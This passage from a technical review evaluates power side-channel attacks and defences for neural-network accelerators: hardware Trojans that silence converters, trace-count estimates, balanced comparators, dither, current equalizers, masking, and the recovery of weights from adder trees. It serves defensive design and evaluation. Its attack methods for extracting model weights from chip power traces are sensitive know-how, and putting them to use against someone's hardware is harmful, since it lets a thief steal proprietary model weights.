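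Wu and colleagues did not run any Trojan detection software, explaining that the tools are not open source. Instead, they argue that their Trojan would evade two of these tools, and their reasoning is strongest for a Trojan added at the factory. FANCI searches a chip's logic for wires that almost never affect an output, as is typical of trigger wires. It might catch a Trojan added to the source code, but it cannot find one that the factory adds to the finished layout, because it never examines the layout. UCI (unused circuit identification) flags parts of a design that have no effect during testing. The researchers argue that it applies mainly to digital Trojans. This argument is weaker than the one about FANCI, because their Trojan has an analog payload but a trigger made of ordinary logic.

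### Converters too coarse to read one cell

Wu and colleagues first suggest using a converter with only 2 or 3 bits (four or eight steps). They expect this to prevent the recovery of most weights, but also to severely limit the workloads the chip can handle. Their simulations covered 8 to 256 steps, so the claim about four steps is an extrapolation.

The number of steps is only half of what determines whether the converter can register a single cell. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, point out that a wider range makes each step coarser at the same number of bits. With equal steps, the step size is roughly

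Δ = I_range / 2^B,

where I_range is the range of currents that the converter covers and B is the number of bits. Suppose the range covers a column of 400 cells, all at full conductance. Even with 256 steps, each step equals the current of 400 / 256 ≈ 1.6 such cells, so no single cell would register.

The simulated attack read most single cells with 32 steps, so if the steps were equal, the range was at most the current of about 32 cells at full conductance, or 8% of the column's maximum. A real chip could have such a range, because most digit images switch on only some of the rows and most cells are below full conductance. But the attack depends on the range, which the designer chooses.

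Kavishwar and Shanbhag show how to choose the range for accuracy. They consider a column that adds 256 one-bit products. With random inputs and weights, the sum averages 64 and has a standard deviation of about 7, so nearly all sums lie between 43 and 85. A converter can concentrate its steps there and treat everything below as one value. Their method for fitting the thresholds to the actual distribution needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and improved the signal-to-noise ratio of the computation by 6 decibels.

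They did not study security, but this type of converter should give the same output for a single cell as for an empty column. It must also draw the same power in both cases. An oscillator or an integrate-and-fire circuit might still pulse at a rate that depends on the current, even if the digital output stays at its minimum.

An attacker could try to get around the lower threshold by leaving other rows on, so that the column sum lies in the sensitive range, and looking for a change when one more row switches on. If a step is larger than one cell's current, only some combinations of rows would reveal that change, so the attacker would need many more queries. Wu and colleagues simulated only the simpler single-row version, so their results on coarse converters provide little evidence about this one.

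Their concern about accuracy now looks too pessimistic, at least for common networks. Dong and colleagues simulated converters whose steps are finer where values are common. After fine-tuning, the image classifiers ResNet-18 and VGG-16 lost 0.3% and 0.5% of accuracy with eight steps. The image classifier Inception-V3 and the language model DistilBERT lost 0.8% and 1.2% with 16 steps.

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by transforming the weights before storing them and digitally undoing the transformation afterwards. In their simulations, vision models lost another 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on average when the converters had 4 bits instead of 6 or 8. Language models lost another 3.0 points, and the smallest ones were already well below their normal accuracy. Four bits give 16 steps, between the eight that Wu and colleagues expect to stop most recovery and the 32 that still allowed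 a good copy.

Methods that restore accuracy may also make single cells easier to read. In Dong and colleagues' example of an eight-step converter with unequal steps, the lowest threshold above zero is 0.0625 and the highest is 6, in arbitrary units. With equal steps up to the same maximum, the lowest would be about 0.86, so the converter with unequal steps responds to currents about 14 times smaller. Karfakis and Gupta's transformation reduces the largest column outputs relative to the typical ones, about fourfold in some layers, so a converter with the same number of bits can cover a narrower range in finer steps.

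Coarse weights weaken the defence further. The ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues simulated stores each weight in 2 bits, so a thief has to distinguish only a few values, and eight converter steps could be more than enough. The number of bits alone does not show whether the defence will work, so a designer who wants to rely on it should also specify the smallest column current that changes the converter's power draw and compare it with the current of one cell at full conductance.

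### Layout masking and dedicated circuits

The second suggestion is layout masking, which should make it harder for the factory to insert a Trojan. Wu and colleagues expect it to raise power and area by about 10% and call this prohibitive. The work they cite for this figure, *Adaptive Masking* (Hiscock, Fournier and colleagues, 2019), does not appear to support it. The paper describes masking that protects secret data against side channels, applied to a stream cipher called Trivium. The device switches the protection on only when needed. According to the abstract, this adds 13.5% to the area compared with a permanently masked version and reduces power by up to 76.2% while full protection is off. The abstract does not mention layouts or Trojans.

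The survey by Sorrentino and colleagues repeats the 10% figure in its table of attacks and defences, which may make it look better established than it is. Designers shouldn't use the figure to argue for or against protecting a layout. It doesn't show the overhead of that protection, and 10% would be low next to the doubling of area and power that Lee and colleagues found for many digital defences. Measured overheads for real layout defences, such as filling the empty space where a Trojan could go, are a better basis for the decision.

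Wu and colleagues also call dedicated circuits that hide the power signal impractical for neuromorphic chips because of their power and area, but give no measurements. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a protection for ferroelectric memory that adds 0.6% to the area and 7.1% to the energy in simulation. It conceals write operations and would not hide the converter's pulses, but it shows that such circuits are not always large. Converters that draw the same current for every input would address this leak more directly. They would help against a malicious factory only if it left the circuit that balances the current intact.

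### Checking that every converter responds

To isolate one converter, the Trojan has to stop nearly all the others, and a chip should be able to detect that. Wu and colleagues do not propose such a check, so the following is an inference from their design and from work on ordinary faults. The chip would occasionally switch on many rows at once and confirm that every converter gives a plausible output. If the Trojan were active, almost all the outputs would be zero or close to it.

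*Combined Array and ADC Structural Test for RRAM-based Multiply-and-Accumulate Circuits* describes a test that checks the cells and converters of a resistive array together. If a manufacturer runs it only once, before shipping, a dormant Trojan will probably pass. The test has to keep running after the sale, between the user's inputs, because the Trojan silences the converters only while someone is stealing weights.

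Suitable fault-detection methods already exist. *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (2024) proposes applying a test input before every computation and comparing the lowest four bits of each column's output with stored values. For an array of 128 columns, the stored values take up 512 bits. If a silenced column outputs zero, it passes only when its stored value is also zero, which happens for about one column in 16 if the values are evenly spread. With more than a hundred silenced columns, the chance that all of them pass is negligible.

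*Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (2024) describes a check that needs no separate test input. Extra columns store the sum of the weights in each row, so their output should equal the sum of the normal outputs. Silencing most converters would make the two differ. But the comparison must tolerate some analog error, and the difference may be small when the attacker drives only one row. A test input that switches on many rows gives a clearer result.

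The hardware for such a test can be simple. *Acore-CIM* (2025) presents a chip whose built-in processor automatically corrects offset and gain errors in all the columns while the system is running. A similar routine could detect silent converters. Because it would need to detect missing outputs rather than small errors, it could use a wide tolerance, which should prevent false alarms from gradual drift in the cells.

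The test could also run infrequently. Suppose each converter serves eight columns, so one query with a single active row gives the attacker eight weights. Reading all 41,000 weights then takes at least 5,125 queries. A check at random moments, on average once every 100 queries, would catch the attacker after about 800 weights, or 2% of the network. If a check takes as long as a query, checking adds about 1% to time and energy. Once a check catches the attacker, the chip would have to refuse further queries, even after a restart, or the attacker could continue.

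The test should detect even a single silent converter. Otherwise the attacker could silence converters one at a time and compare the total power before and after. A monitor on the supply line could also detect mass silencing, because silencing nearly all the converters would cut total power to about a fifth if they really use 80% of it.

A factory that can add the Trojan can also disable a test on the same chip, or make the Trojan stop silencing the converters whenever the test runs. Running the test at random times makes this harder, though the Trojan might still detect the test input. A separate processor from another supplier could choose the test inputs and compare the results. To pass this check, the Trojan would have to generate believable outputs for the converters it had silenced, which would take far more circuitry than the fraction of a percent it occupies now.

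## Making the converters draw the same current

If a converter drew the same current whatever its column's output, a thief could learn nothing from its pulses, even after silencing all its neighbours. Sapui and Tahoori (2024), in *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators*, designed a comparator to do this. In simulation, the protected unit showed no leakage in a million traces and used 50.25% more power. Whether this protects the weights depends on the array, which the new comparator leaves unchanged.

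### A comparator and its mirror image

Sapui and Tahoori simulated a resistive accelerator that processes handwritten digits. Their attacker chooses the inputs, measures the supply current, and knows the size of the crossbar and the type of converter but not the weights. The simulation included variation between cells, the wiring that delivers power, and measurement noise at one hundredth of the signal's power.

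The converters alone showed leakage within 7,000 traces, and the whole unit did within 8,000. Neither CPA nor the leakage test detected leakage from the crossbar alone in a million traces. Sapui and Tahoori therefore changed only the comparators inside the converters.

A comparator detects which of two voltages is higher. A converter uses comparators to compare the column's output with reference voltages, and assembles its number from the results. In the usual latch design, two output wires start at the supply voltage, and both voltages begin to fall when the comparator switches on. One falls faster, depending on which input is higher, and feedback then pulls that wire to ground and raises the other back to the supply voltage. The supply has to recharge the grounded wire before the next comparison. No two wires are exactly alike, so recharging takes slightly more charge after one result than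 after the other.

The defence adds a second comparator with the two inputs swapped. Suppose a comparator draws 10 femtocoulombs when its left input is larger and 12 when its right input is larger. The second comparator always gives the opposite output, so the pair draws 22 femtocoulombs either way.

Swapping the inputs hides which voltage was higher, but it may not hide how close the two were. When they are nearly equal, both comparators take longer to decide. If each then draws 1 femtocoulomb more, the total rises to 24. This possible leak is inferred from the symmetry of the pair, and nobody has measured it. Sapui's dissertation shows that the protected comparator's power hardly changes with the average of its two inputs, but inputs with the same average can be close together or far apart.

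An attack on another type of converter suggests that the gap is worth testing. In *An Analog Side-Channel Attack on a High-Speed Asynchronous SAR ADC*, Takahashi, Miki and Nagata (2023) attacked a converter whose symmetrical circuit hides the sign and size of its input. They recovered both by training a neural network for each.

With the second comparator, CPA failed and the leakage test detected no leakage in a million traces. Sapui and Tahoori compare the 50.25% power overhead with the 100% that duplicating the whole unit would add. If the second comparator draws as much as the first, the original comparators must have used about half of the unit's power, so the overhead would be smaller on a chip with more efficient comparators. The area overhead does not grow with the size of the network, because the arrays share converters. This holds only if a larger network uses the same converters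 in turn, which takes more time.

Real comparators never match perfectly, and a million traces may be too few to reveal the mismatch. Suppose the second comparator cancels all but 5% of the leak. The correlation falls to a twentieth, so the attacker needs 400 times as many traces, or 2.8 million instead of 7,000. The chip would probably pass the test, but at a thousand queries a second the attack would take only 47 minutes. Sapui expects a similar weakness in an encryption circuit with a complementary copy of its memory array, because variation between the cells leaves some leakage that eventually allows an attacker to recover the key.

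The tests before and after the change also use different numbers of active rows. In the dissertation, the unprotected circuit has 16 and the protected one has eight. Fewer rows produce smaller column currents, so the leakage test has a smaller signal to detect, but they also reduce interference from other weights, which should help CPA. Testing both circuits with the same number of rows would show how much of the improvement comes from the comparator.

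### Two simulations of the array

The dissertation estimates how many traces an attacker would need to recover the weights from each phase of the computation. In the evaluation phase, the columns add up their currents. In the activation phase, an analog circuit compresses the result with the smooth function tanh, and a comparator can then digitise it. The table gives the estimated traces to disclosure for three amounts of decoupling capacitance. Decoupling capacitors sit between the supply line and ground and smooth the current.

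| Decoupling capacitance | ReRAM, evaluation | ReRAM, activation | MRAM, evaluation | MRAM, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 567 | 1,276 | 772 | 2,067 |
| Medium | 435 | 977 | 625 | 1,480 |
| High | 343 | 772 | 473 | 1,112 |

Sapui calculated these trace counts from simulated correlations, using N ≈ z² / ρ² with z = 5, rather than counting traces in completed attacks. In every row, leakage appears in fewer traces during evaluation than during activation, so the array leaks more than the circuits after it.

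That conflicts with the earlier simulation. By the same formula, an attack that fails with a million traces implies a correlation below 0.005, but the dissertation's correlations for the evaluation phase range from 0.18 to 0.27.

Part of the gap may come from the way the two studies predict power. Sapui and Tahoori used a Hamming-weight model, which counts the 1s in a binary number. This works for digital registers but suits column currents badly. The number 7 has three 1s and 8 has only one, although a weight of 8 produces the larger current. The dissertation instead models how a column wire charges. Leaving out a small leak, the energy follows

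E ∝ [1 − exp(−t · G / C)]²,

where t is the evaluation time, G the total conductance of the active cells and C the capacitance of the wire. For a wire of 100 femtofarads and an evaluation time of 2 nanoseconds, the expression gives about 0.03 for 10 microsiemens and 0.30 for 40. The energy rises ninefold while the conductance rises fourfold. Because the two are not proportional, an attacker who varies several rows can more easily tell the guesses apart.

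But a poor power model would not completely hide a strong leak. For evenly spread 8-bit numbers, the Hamming weight has a correlation of about 0.6 with the number itself. A leak with a correlation of 0.2 would still appear at about 0.12, which takes roughly 1,700 traces to exploit. The leakage test needs no power model, and it also detected no leak in the crossbar. The two simulations may have counted different currents, for instance if only one included the circuits that drive the rows. Sapui does not reconcile the results.

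Until someone does, designers should assume that the array leaks. The chip that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured revealed its input through the lines that feed the array. In the tumour detector that Wang, Wu and colleagues simulated, the array's power consumption also revealed more detail than the converters' did. If the dissertation's estimates are right, balanced comparators do not stop the larger leak, and a chip that uses 50% more power for them would still expose its weights within a few hundred traces.

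A designer could try to balance the array in a similar way. If the two conductances that store a signed weight always add up to the same total, the pair draws the same current from the supply whatever the weight. With a total of 50 microsiemens, a pair of 40 and 10 stands for +30 and a pair of 10 and 40 for −30, and both draw 10 microamperes at 0.2 volts. This follows from Ohm's law but needs testing. Small weights would no longer draw less current, and errors in programming the cells would still leak some information about the weights.

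The estimates also suggest starting with the first layer. In a simulated three-layer ReRAM network, the evaluation phase of the first layer leaked within an estimated 517 traces, the second within 866 and the third within 1,737. The number rises because each tanh circuit compresses the signals that reach the next layer. An attacker also directly controls the first layer's inputs.

Sapui and Tahoori point out that memory cells with a larger ratio between high and low resistance make the computation more reliable but less secure, because their states also become easier to distinguish in the power trace.

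### Resolution and dither

Changing the converter's resolution makes little difference to these attacks. The dissertation reports a median of 360 traces to disclosure with 6-bit converters, 430 with 8-bit and 540 with 10-bit. The coarse converters that might hinder the Trojan would therefore leak the weights after slightly fewer traces. Moving from 8 to 10 bits means the attacker needs about 26% more traces, but it multiplies converter power by about 16 if noise limits the converter, so that each bit roughly quadruples its power.

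Dither is a small random signal added to the converter's input so that the same column output does not always fall into the same step. With 8-bit converters, dither raised the median number of traces needed for a successful attack from 430 to 690, and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded within 1,000 traces from 97% to 81%.

This defence is weak, because an attacker making a thousand queries a second can collect the extra 260 traces in about a quarter of a second. Those traces correspond to a drop in correlation from about 0.24 to 0.19. Stronger dither would hide more but add errors to the network's results, and the attacker could still average it away over repeated queries. The dissertation doesn't report figures for the loss of accuracy.

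Dither has also failed to fully protect other converters. *S2ADC* (Jeong, Chandrakasan and Lee, 2020) discusses an earlier design that used dither to protect the line carrying the converter's reference voltage. The most significant bit of a sine wave still leaked, and the main supply line had no protection.

### Random delays and larger capacitors

Sapui also proposes random delays in the comparator's path. A random number sets the delay for each inference, so the same step appears at a slightly different moment in each trace. The dissertation does not report trace counts or overheads for this defence.

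An attacker can undo some of the shift. The dissertation's attacks on neural networks begin by aligning each trace with a reference, and can also stretch or compress the trace locally around the important edges. Sapui notes that the attack on multilayer networks tolerates mild misalignment, the kind that small delays produce.

Delays also leave the total charge unchanged, so an attacker who adds up the current over a window long enough to contain every possible delay gets the same total, with somewhat more noise. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* found similarly that when slow sampling made the analog step hard to locate, the average power still gave the right filter size if an attacker could calculate it.

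In the dissertation's estimates, larger decoupling capacitors help the attacker. Going from low to high capacitance reduces the number of traces needed to attack ReRAM's evaluation phase from 567 to 343. The power network suppresses fast switching noise but lets the slower column currents through, so the remaining signal follows the weights more closely.

The dissertation's text and table conflict on the activation phase. According to the text, more capacitance makes this leak less visible, but in the table the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.18 for ReRAM and from 0.11 to 0.15 for MRAM. The text is physically more plausible, because activation produces short bursts that capacitors should smooth. But the numbers are the only evidence, and a designer should not count on capacitors in either phase without new simulations or a measurement.

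Capacitors and a realistic power network each made attacks harder, but neither came close to stopping them. A simple classifier that assigned each stretch of the trace to its layer was right 92% of the time with low capacitance and 84% with high. In simulation, CPA on an encryption operation in ReRAM needed 111 traces without a power network and 197 with a realistic one.

### What a constant current costs

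A designer can flatten the current of the whole converter instead of balancing its comparators. *Analog CiM Security Analysis* tested this against its own attack on oscillator-based converters. In the first stage of that attack, the attacker learns how the weight values are distributed within each row. In the second, the attacker applies different patterns to the crossbar and uses the change in power to work out the position of each weight.

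The first stage removes much of the uncertainty. A row of four weights, each −1, 0 or +1, has 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. If the attacker learns that the row holds two +1s, one 0 and one −1, only 12 remain.

Flattening adds a second load that draws the difference between the converter's current and its peak, which hides both the distribution and the positions. Suppose a converter averages 40 microamperes and peaks at 100. Holding the combined current at 100 microamperes takes 2.5 times the energy, since the supply voltage and conversion time stay the same. If converters use 60% of the chip's energy, the chip's total energy use rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.9 times the original.

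The ratio of peak to average current determines this overhead, so lowering the peak first reduces it. Two such converters that share a flattening circuit and never peak together might draw a combined peak of 140 microamperes and an average of 80, which lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.75. The designer has to guarantee that the peaks never coincide, because any current above the constant level shows up at the supply.

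According to the thesis's abstract, flattening protected the converter but added significant energy overhead. The thesis also tested a PUF made of memristors, which mimics the current that the converter would draw for different results, so the attacker has trouble telling which part of the current comes from the real converter. This needed much less energy than flattening, though the abstract still calls the overhead significant and recommends work on more efficient designs. The university has embargoed the full thesis until 10 December 2026, and the abstract gives no percentages to compare with the 50.25% for balanced comparators.

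The abstract also does not include how well imitation protected the weights. A PUF's values differ from chip to chip, which may help, because an attacker who trains on a second chip should learn less about the victim's. But the values on any one chip stay the same. If the imitation depends only on them, an attacker could measure it with known inputs, such as an array with every row switched off, and subtract it. A test of this defence should therefore let the attacker train on the protected chip itself.

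### What a trained network can read

The choice of attack matters as much as the number of traces. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues trained six types of neural network to read the output of their emulated converter from its power consumption. They recorded 100 traces for each of the 256 possible outputs, or 25,600 in all. On new traces taken under the same conditions, their transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) reached 93% accuracy, the next-best design 84%, and a basic convolutional network 64%. A designer who tested a defence only with the convolutional network would underestimate the leak.

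Siyadatzadeh and colleagues do not specify whether the 93% accuracy counts individual bits or whole outputs. The network predicts the eight bits of each output separately, so if the figure counts bits and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 0.93⁸ ≈ 56% of the time. That lower accuracy would not protect the weights, because the attack repeats each reading.

Their robustness tests are directly relevant to random delays. During training, they shifted the traces in time, stretched them slightly, rescaled them and added noise, so that the network would learn to ignore such changes. All the training traces were recorded at a clock frequency of 40 megahertz and a supply voltage of 0.9 volts, but they also tested the network at half and twice that frequency and at 0.8 to 1.1 volts. They report that its accuracy stayed high, while that of the two next-best networks dropped significantly.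 A defence that only varies the clock or the supply voltage is therefore unlikely to stop this kind of attack.

Siyadatzadeh and colleagues did not test any defence. Their emulated converter also leaves out the array's current and the power a real oscillator would draw, so the result shows how much a counter's switching can reveal under favourable measurement conditions.

### A measured converter with an isolated supply

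The best evidence from fabricated chips comes from a converter for sensors. Jeong and colleagues protected it with a current equalizer, a circuit that other researchers first proposed for an AES encryption chip. The equalizer prevents the external power supply from powering the converter directly.

The equalizer contains three identical capacitors that take turns. At any moment, one charges from the outside supply, another powers the circuit, and the third discharges to a fixed voltage. This discharge hides the data because each capacitor then draws the same charge from the supply every time, however much the circuit used. For example, a 12-picofarad capacitor that charges to 1.2 volts and discharges to 0.8 volts always takes 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 picocoulombs. If the circuit uses only half of that charge, the equalizer discards the other half.

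Jeong and colleagues built a 12-bit converter in a 65-nanometre process, with a separate equalizer for each of its four main blocks. To attack it, they trained neural networks on 500,000 conversions by one chip and then used them to decode the supply current of three others. When the converter was unprotected, the networks got more than 99% of the bits right, except for the least significant. The attack also worked on two commercial converters from different manufacturers.

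With the equalizers on and the networks retrained, the attack's accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. On one chip, however, the top three bits remained somewhat readable. The attack had previously reproduced a heart signal perfectly, but with the equalizers on it produced apparently random values.

The protection raised the converter's power from 83.2 to 158.5 microwatts (91%) and its area from 0.34 to 0.50 square millimetres (47%). The signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio hardly changed, falling from 69.3 to 69.2 decibels. If converters used 60% of an accelerator's energy before protection, the same power overhead would raise the total by about 54%, close to the simulated figure for balanced comparators.

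Jeong and colleagues consider the attack on the exceptional chip ineffective because frequent errors in the top bits badly distort the signal. That is reasonable for a heart signal, which passes only once, but a weight thief can have the same value converted repeatedly. If the attack reads a bit correctly 55% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 conversions is right about 99.9% of the time. An accelerator therefore needs to keep the attacker's accuracy on each bit much closer to 50% than a sensor does.

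*Secure analog-to-digital conversion against power side-channel attack* (Jeong, 2020) reports that the same converter resisted attacks using a convolutional network less well than attacks using simpler networks, because the equalizer itself has weaker leaks. The converter still protected a significant portion of the information.

An equalizer does not depend on what the circuit behind it computes, so the same principle could carry over from encryption circuits to converters. For the same reason, an equalizer could in theory cover the array too, which balanced comparators cannot do.

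The obstacle is size. Suppose an array has 100 columns that draw 10 microamperes each, or 1 milliampere in total, for 100 nanoseconds. If the supply voltage may sag by 0.1 volts, each capacitor needs

C = I · t / ΔV = 1 mA × 100 ns / 0.1 V = 1 nanofarad,

and the equalizer needs three of them. That is about 17 times the 174 picofarads in the equalizers that Jeong and colleagues built. The sag would also change the voltages across the cells and so distort the weighted sums, unless a regulator corrected it. Speed adds to the difficulty, because the prototype makes 1.25 million conversions a second, while the array on the Ulm chip runs through 200 million cycles.

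Equalizers also do nothing about the magnetic field above the chip, because the data-dependent current still circulates between the capacitors and the circuit, where a nearby probe can pick it up. Lee and Chandrakasan list this vulnerability along with the area and power overhead in *Secure Analog-to-Digital Converters*. In *Analog-to-Digital Converters for Secure and Emerging AIoT Applications*, a thesis on both secure converters and converters for resistive compute-in-memory, Chen (2023) also considers the overhead too large for small connected devices.

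Lee and Chandrakasan instead favour random mapping. It applies to successive-approximation converters, which find their output by binary search, one bit at a time. The converter randomises each step of the search, so the same result produces a different power trace each time. They report low overheads in area, power and performance, and good protection against power and electromagnetic attacks. A 12-bit chip with this protection makes 40 million conversions a second and occupies 0.075 square millimetres.

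On average, each output can produce 9 × 10¹² different traces. If the mean of those traces still depends on the output, a weight thief can estimate that mean from far fewer traces, as with dither. A test of the converter for use in an accelerator should hold one conversion fixed, average thousands of its traces and compare the result with that of a neighbouring output.

Random mapping also does not suit the oscillator-based converters in the Delft thesis and in the attack by Siyadatzadeh and colleagues, because those converters count pulses instead of searching for the result. Lee and Chandrakasan leave attacks on such time-based converters, and ways to protect them, to future research. For these designs, the evidence for a defence still consists of the Delft evaluation of flattening and imitation.

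## Masked and balanced digital accelerators

Digital accelerators have the best-tested defences against power analysis. Researchers have built several into chips and attacked them with a million traces or more, whereas most defences for analog accelerators exist only in simulation. Two chips from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use masking, and measurements of them give a good idea of what masking stops and how much overhead it adds. But analog designers cannot copy it directly, because it relies on a property of digital logic that a crossbar lacks.

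### Three shares for every bit

Masked hardware for neural networks began with *MaskedNet* (2019), which also describes an attack on an unprotected design. The attack targets the registers of an adder tree, which sums the products of weights and inputs. The attacker calculates how many register bits would flip for each possible combination of weights, then looks for the combination whose predicted flips best match the measured power. The number of combinations grows exponentially with depth in the tree, so the early stages are the easiest targets.

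In *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) protect both weights and inputs with threshold implementation, a form of masking that splits every bit into three shares. The bit equals the exclusive-or (XOR) of its shares, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A 1 becomes 100, 010, 001 or 111 at random, and a 0 becomes 000, 011, 101 or 110. In both cases, any two of the shares are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, so two shares alone reveal nothing about the bit.

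The chip must then compute without bringing all three shares together. To combine two bits b and c in an AND gate, for example, it can use three separate circuits:

t₁ = b₂c₂ ⊕ b₂c₃ ⊕ b₃c₂

t₂ = b₃c₃ ⊕ b₃c₁ ⊕ b₁c₃

t₃ = b₁c₁ ⊕ b₁c₂ ⊕ b₂c₁

Here ⊕ stands for XOR and the subscripts number the shares. The nine products cover every pairing of a share of b with a share of c, so the XOR of the three outputs equals b AND c. Each circuit lacks one share of each input. For example, the circuit for t₁ never receives b₁ or c₁. This guards against leaks from glitches. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output can flip several times before it settles, and the number of flips depends on all its inputs. If all three shares entered one gate, its glitches could expose the secret even when its final output did not.

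The next gate also needs evenly random shares, which these three circuits don't produce. When b and c are both 0, the outputs are 000 in seven of 16 cases, instead of the four that even randomness would give. Adding fresh random bits restores the balance but requires extra hardware. Lee and colleagues report that using threshold implementation for the multiply-and-accumulate circuits raised an accelerator's energy consumption by a factor of 37.9.

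A simple model shows why the supply current reveals so little, even though all the shares draw on the same supply. In this model, the current follows the number of 1s among the three shares. If the masked bit is 0, there are no 1s a quarter of the time and two the rest of the time. If it is 1, there are three 1s a quarter of the time and one the rest of the time. The average is 1.5 and the variance 0.75 in both cases. Only the asymmetry of the distribution differs, and in a noisy measurement an attacker needs far more traces to estimate asymmetry than an average.

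### A masked chip with 64% more area

Maji and colleagues reduced the overhead by restricting the weights to powers of two. To multiply by 8, for example, the chip shifts the input three places and sets the sign with an XOR. Both operations work on each share separately and need no random bits. Adding the results is harder because a carry depends on several bits at once. According to Lee and colleagues, the accumulator avoids combining shares that are not jointly random, and adds fresh random bits where it must combine them. A small cipher, also built from three shares, supplies those bits.

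An attacker can also compare different parts of a single trace, because the network uses the same input in many multiplications. New shares for every inference do not necessarily prevent this attack, called horizontal power analysis. The chip counters it by shuffling the order of the inputs before the multiplications.

The chip measures 0.159 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process and runs at 125 megahertz. Maji and colleagues report 64% more area, 5.5 times the energy and security beyond 2 million traces. At a thousand inferences a second, an attacker could collect that many traces in 33 minutes, so the measurement alone would be weak evidence of security for a product used for years. The security case also rests on the mathematics of the shares, under which there should be no leak in the averages as long as the three shares leak independently.

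The area figure includes both the logic and the larger memory (Maji, 2022). In a later comparison by the same research group, throughput per unit of area fell by a factor of 2.30. The two figures agree if the protection also cut throughput by about 30%, or if the later comparison left out some of the memory.

Restricting the weights to powers of two had a negligible effect on accuracy in tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures. The networks were small, so the result may not hold for large image or language models.

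### Masked compute-in-memory

*A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) presents the first compute-in-memory macro protected against both power analysis and taps on the wires to external memory. The macro is digital, with logic gates placed among the memory cells, and needs no converters. The chip receives encrypted weights and decrypts them internally.

Most digital designs of this type multiply single bits with AND gates. Ashok and colleagues use XNOR gates instead, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal. If 0 stands for −1 and 1 for +1, this is ordinary multiplication. An XNOR also works on each share separately:

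t_j = b_j XNOR c_j, for j = 1, 2, 3.

An XNOR is an inverted XOR, and three inversions amount to one, so the XOR of the three outputs is b XNOR c. No circuit receives more than one share of each input, and the outputs stay random without fresh random bits. *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications* (Ashok, 2024) puts the size of a shared multiplier at 6 gate-equivalents, compared with 48 for a shared AND gate with its registers and random bits. The macro has to convert numbers to and from the new format at its edge, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

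The adders needed a similar change. A half adder, which adds two bits, produces its carry with an AND gate, so the carry is 1 only a quarter of the time. A full adder adds three bits and carries when at least two are 1, which happens half the time. Its shares stay closer to evenly random, so the chip uses only full adders. Ashok and colleagues warn against filling an empty input with three known zeros, because that would turn the full adder into a half adder and make the carry uneven again.

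These rules are looser than those of a strict threshold implementation because they require only approximate uniformity. The designers describe this as enough for practical security, but it makes the chip depend more on testing. Neither CPA nor the leakage test succeeded even with more than a million traces, under measurement conditions that Ashok and colleagues describe as ideal for an attacker. They expect the protection to last much longer in normal operation.

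The overhead is considerable. The table gives their measurements with 4-bit weights at 0.55 volts and 80 megahertz.

| Measure | 1-bit inputs, unprotected | 1-bit inputs, protected | 8-bit inputs, unprotected | 8-bit inputs, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (billion operations per second) | 41.0 | 81.9 | 9.10 | 10.2 |
| Energy efficiency (trillion operations per second per watt) | 90.2 | 6.94 | 14.4 | 0.89 |
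| Area efficiency (trillion operations per second per mm²) | 3.01 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.061 |

Ashok and colleagues report that the protected circuit needs 13.0 times the energy and 6.2 times the area for the same throughput, but these figures are for 1-bit inputs. With 8-bit inputs, their table gives about 16 times the energy and 11 times the area. The protected circuit itself is about 12 times as large as the unprotected one, calculated by dividing throughput by area efficiency. It is twice as fast with 1-bit inputs, which partly offsets its size, but only 12% faster with 8-bit inputs. The journal version, *Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications with Input and Model Security* (Ashok et al., 2025), reports a somewhat better energy efficiency of 8.1.

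Hiding has added less energy and area than masking. Ashok and colleagues compare their chip with a 40-nanometre accelerator from 2023 whose protection multiplied energy by 1.76 and area by 2.27 at the same throughput. Lee and colleagues explain that this accelerator randomises both the order of the multiplications and the circuit that performs each one, estimates how much power the circuits are drawing, and adds a load to keep the total constant. The leakage test detected a leak after 55 million traces, but CPA still failed with 200 million. Those counts do not prove that the accelerator is safer than the MIT chip, since measurement noise affects them and Ashok and colleagues deliberately tested in conditions that favoured the attacker. They do suggest that a designer should consider hiding before accepting a thirteenfold increase in energy.

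### Reading weights from an adder tree

Unprotected digital compute-in-memory readily leaks its weights, at least in simulation. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) simulated, at gate level, a small 40-nanometre design that stores 4-bit weights in static memory and adds up their products in an adder tree. As in the attacks on crossbars, the attacker drives one row at a time, so only one weight enters the tree.

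The power then depends on how many of that weight's four bits are 1. Mir and colleagues used a standard clustering method to sort the traces into five groups, for zero to four 1s. This identifies 0 and 15 immediately, but 7, 11, 13 and 14 all contain three 1s in binary. To separate these four, the attacker switches on a second row with a known weight of 1. The sums are 8, 12, 14 and 15, which contain one, two, three and four 1s. Similar combinations identify the remaining values, and the attack recovered every weight.

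The traces contained no noise. Mir and colleagues argue that the groups are far enough apart for the attack to survive some noise, but they did not test this. Their attack is still a useful warning about defences that hide only the size of a weight, because the attacker needed only the number of 1s in a few sums, not a direct measurement of the weight's value.

A later paper from the same group, *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026), evaluates two countermeasures for this kind of memory, called the balanced obfuscated path and the glitch-aware countermeasure. Both made power attacks significantly harder. The balanced version adds less area and runs faster, while the glitch-aware version protects better against advanced attacks. The abstract gives no trace counts or percentages, and Delft's repository will release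 the full text on 7 December 2026. Until then, designers can use these results to choose between the two, but not to compare them with the MIT chips.

### A counter that never stands still

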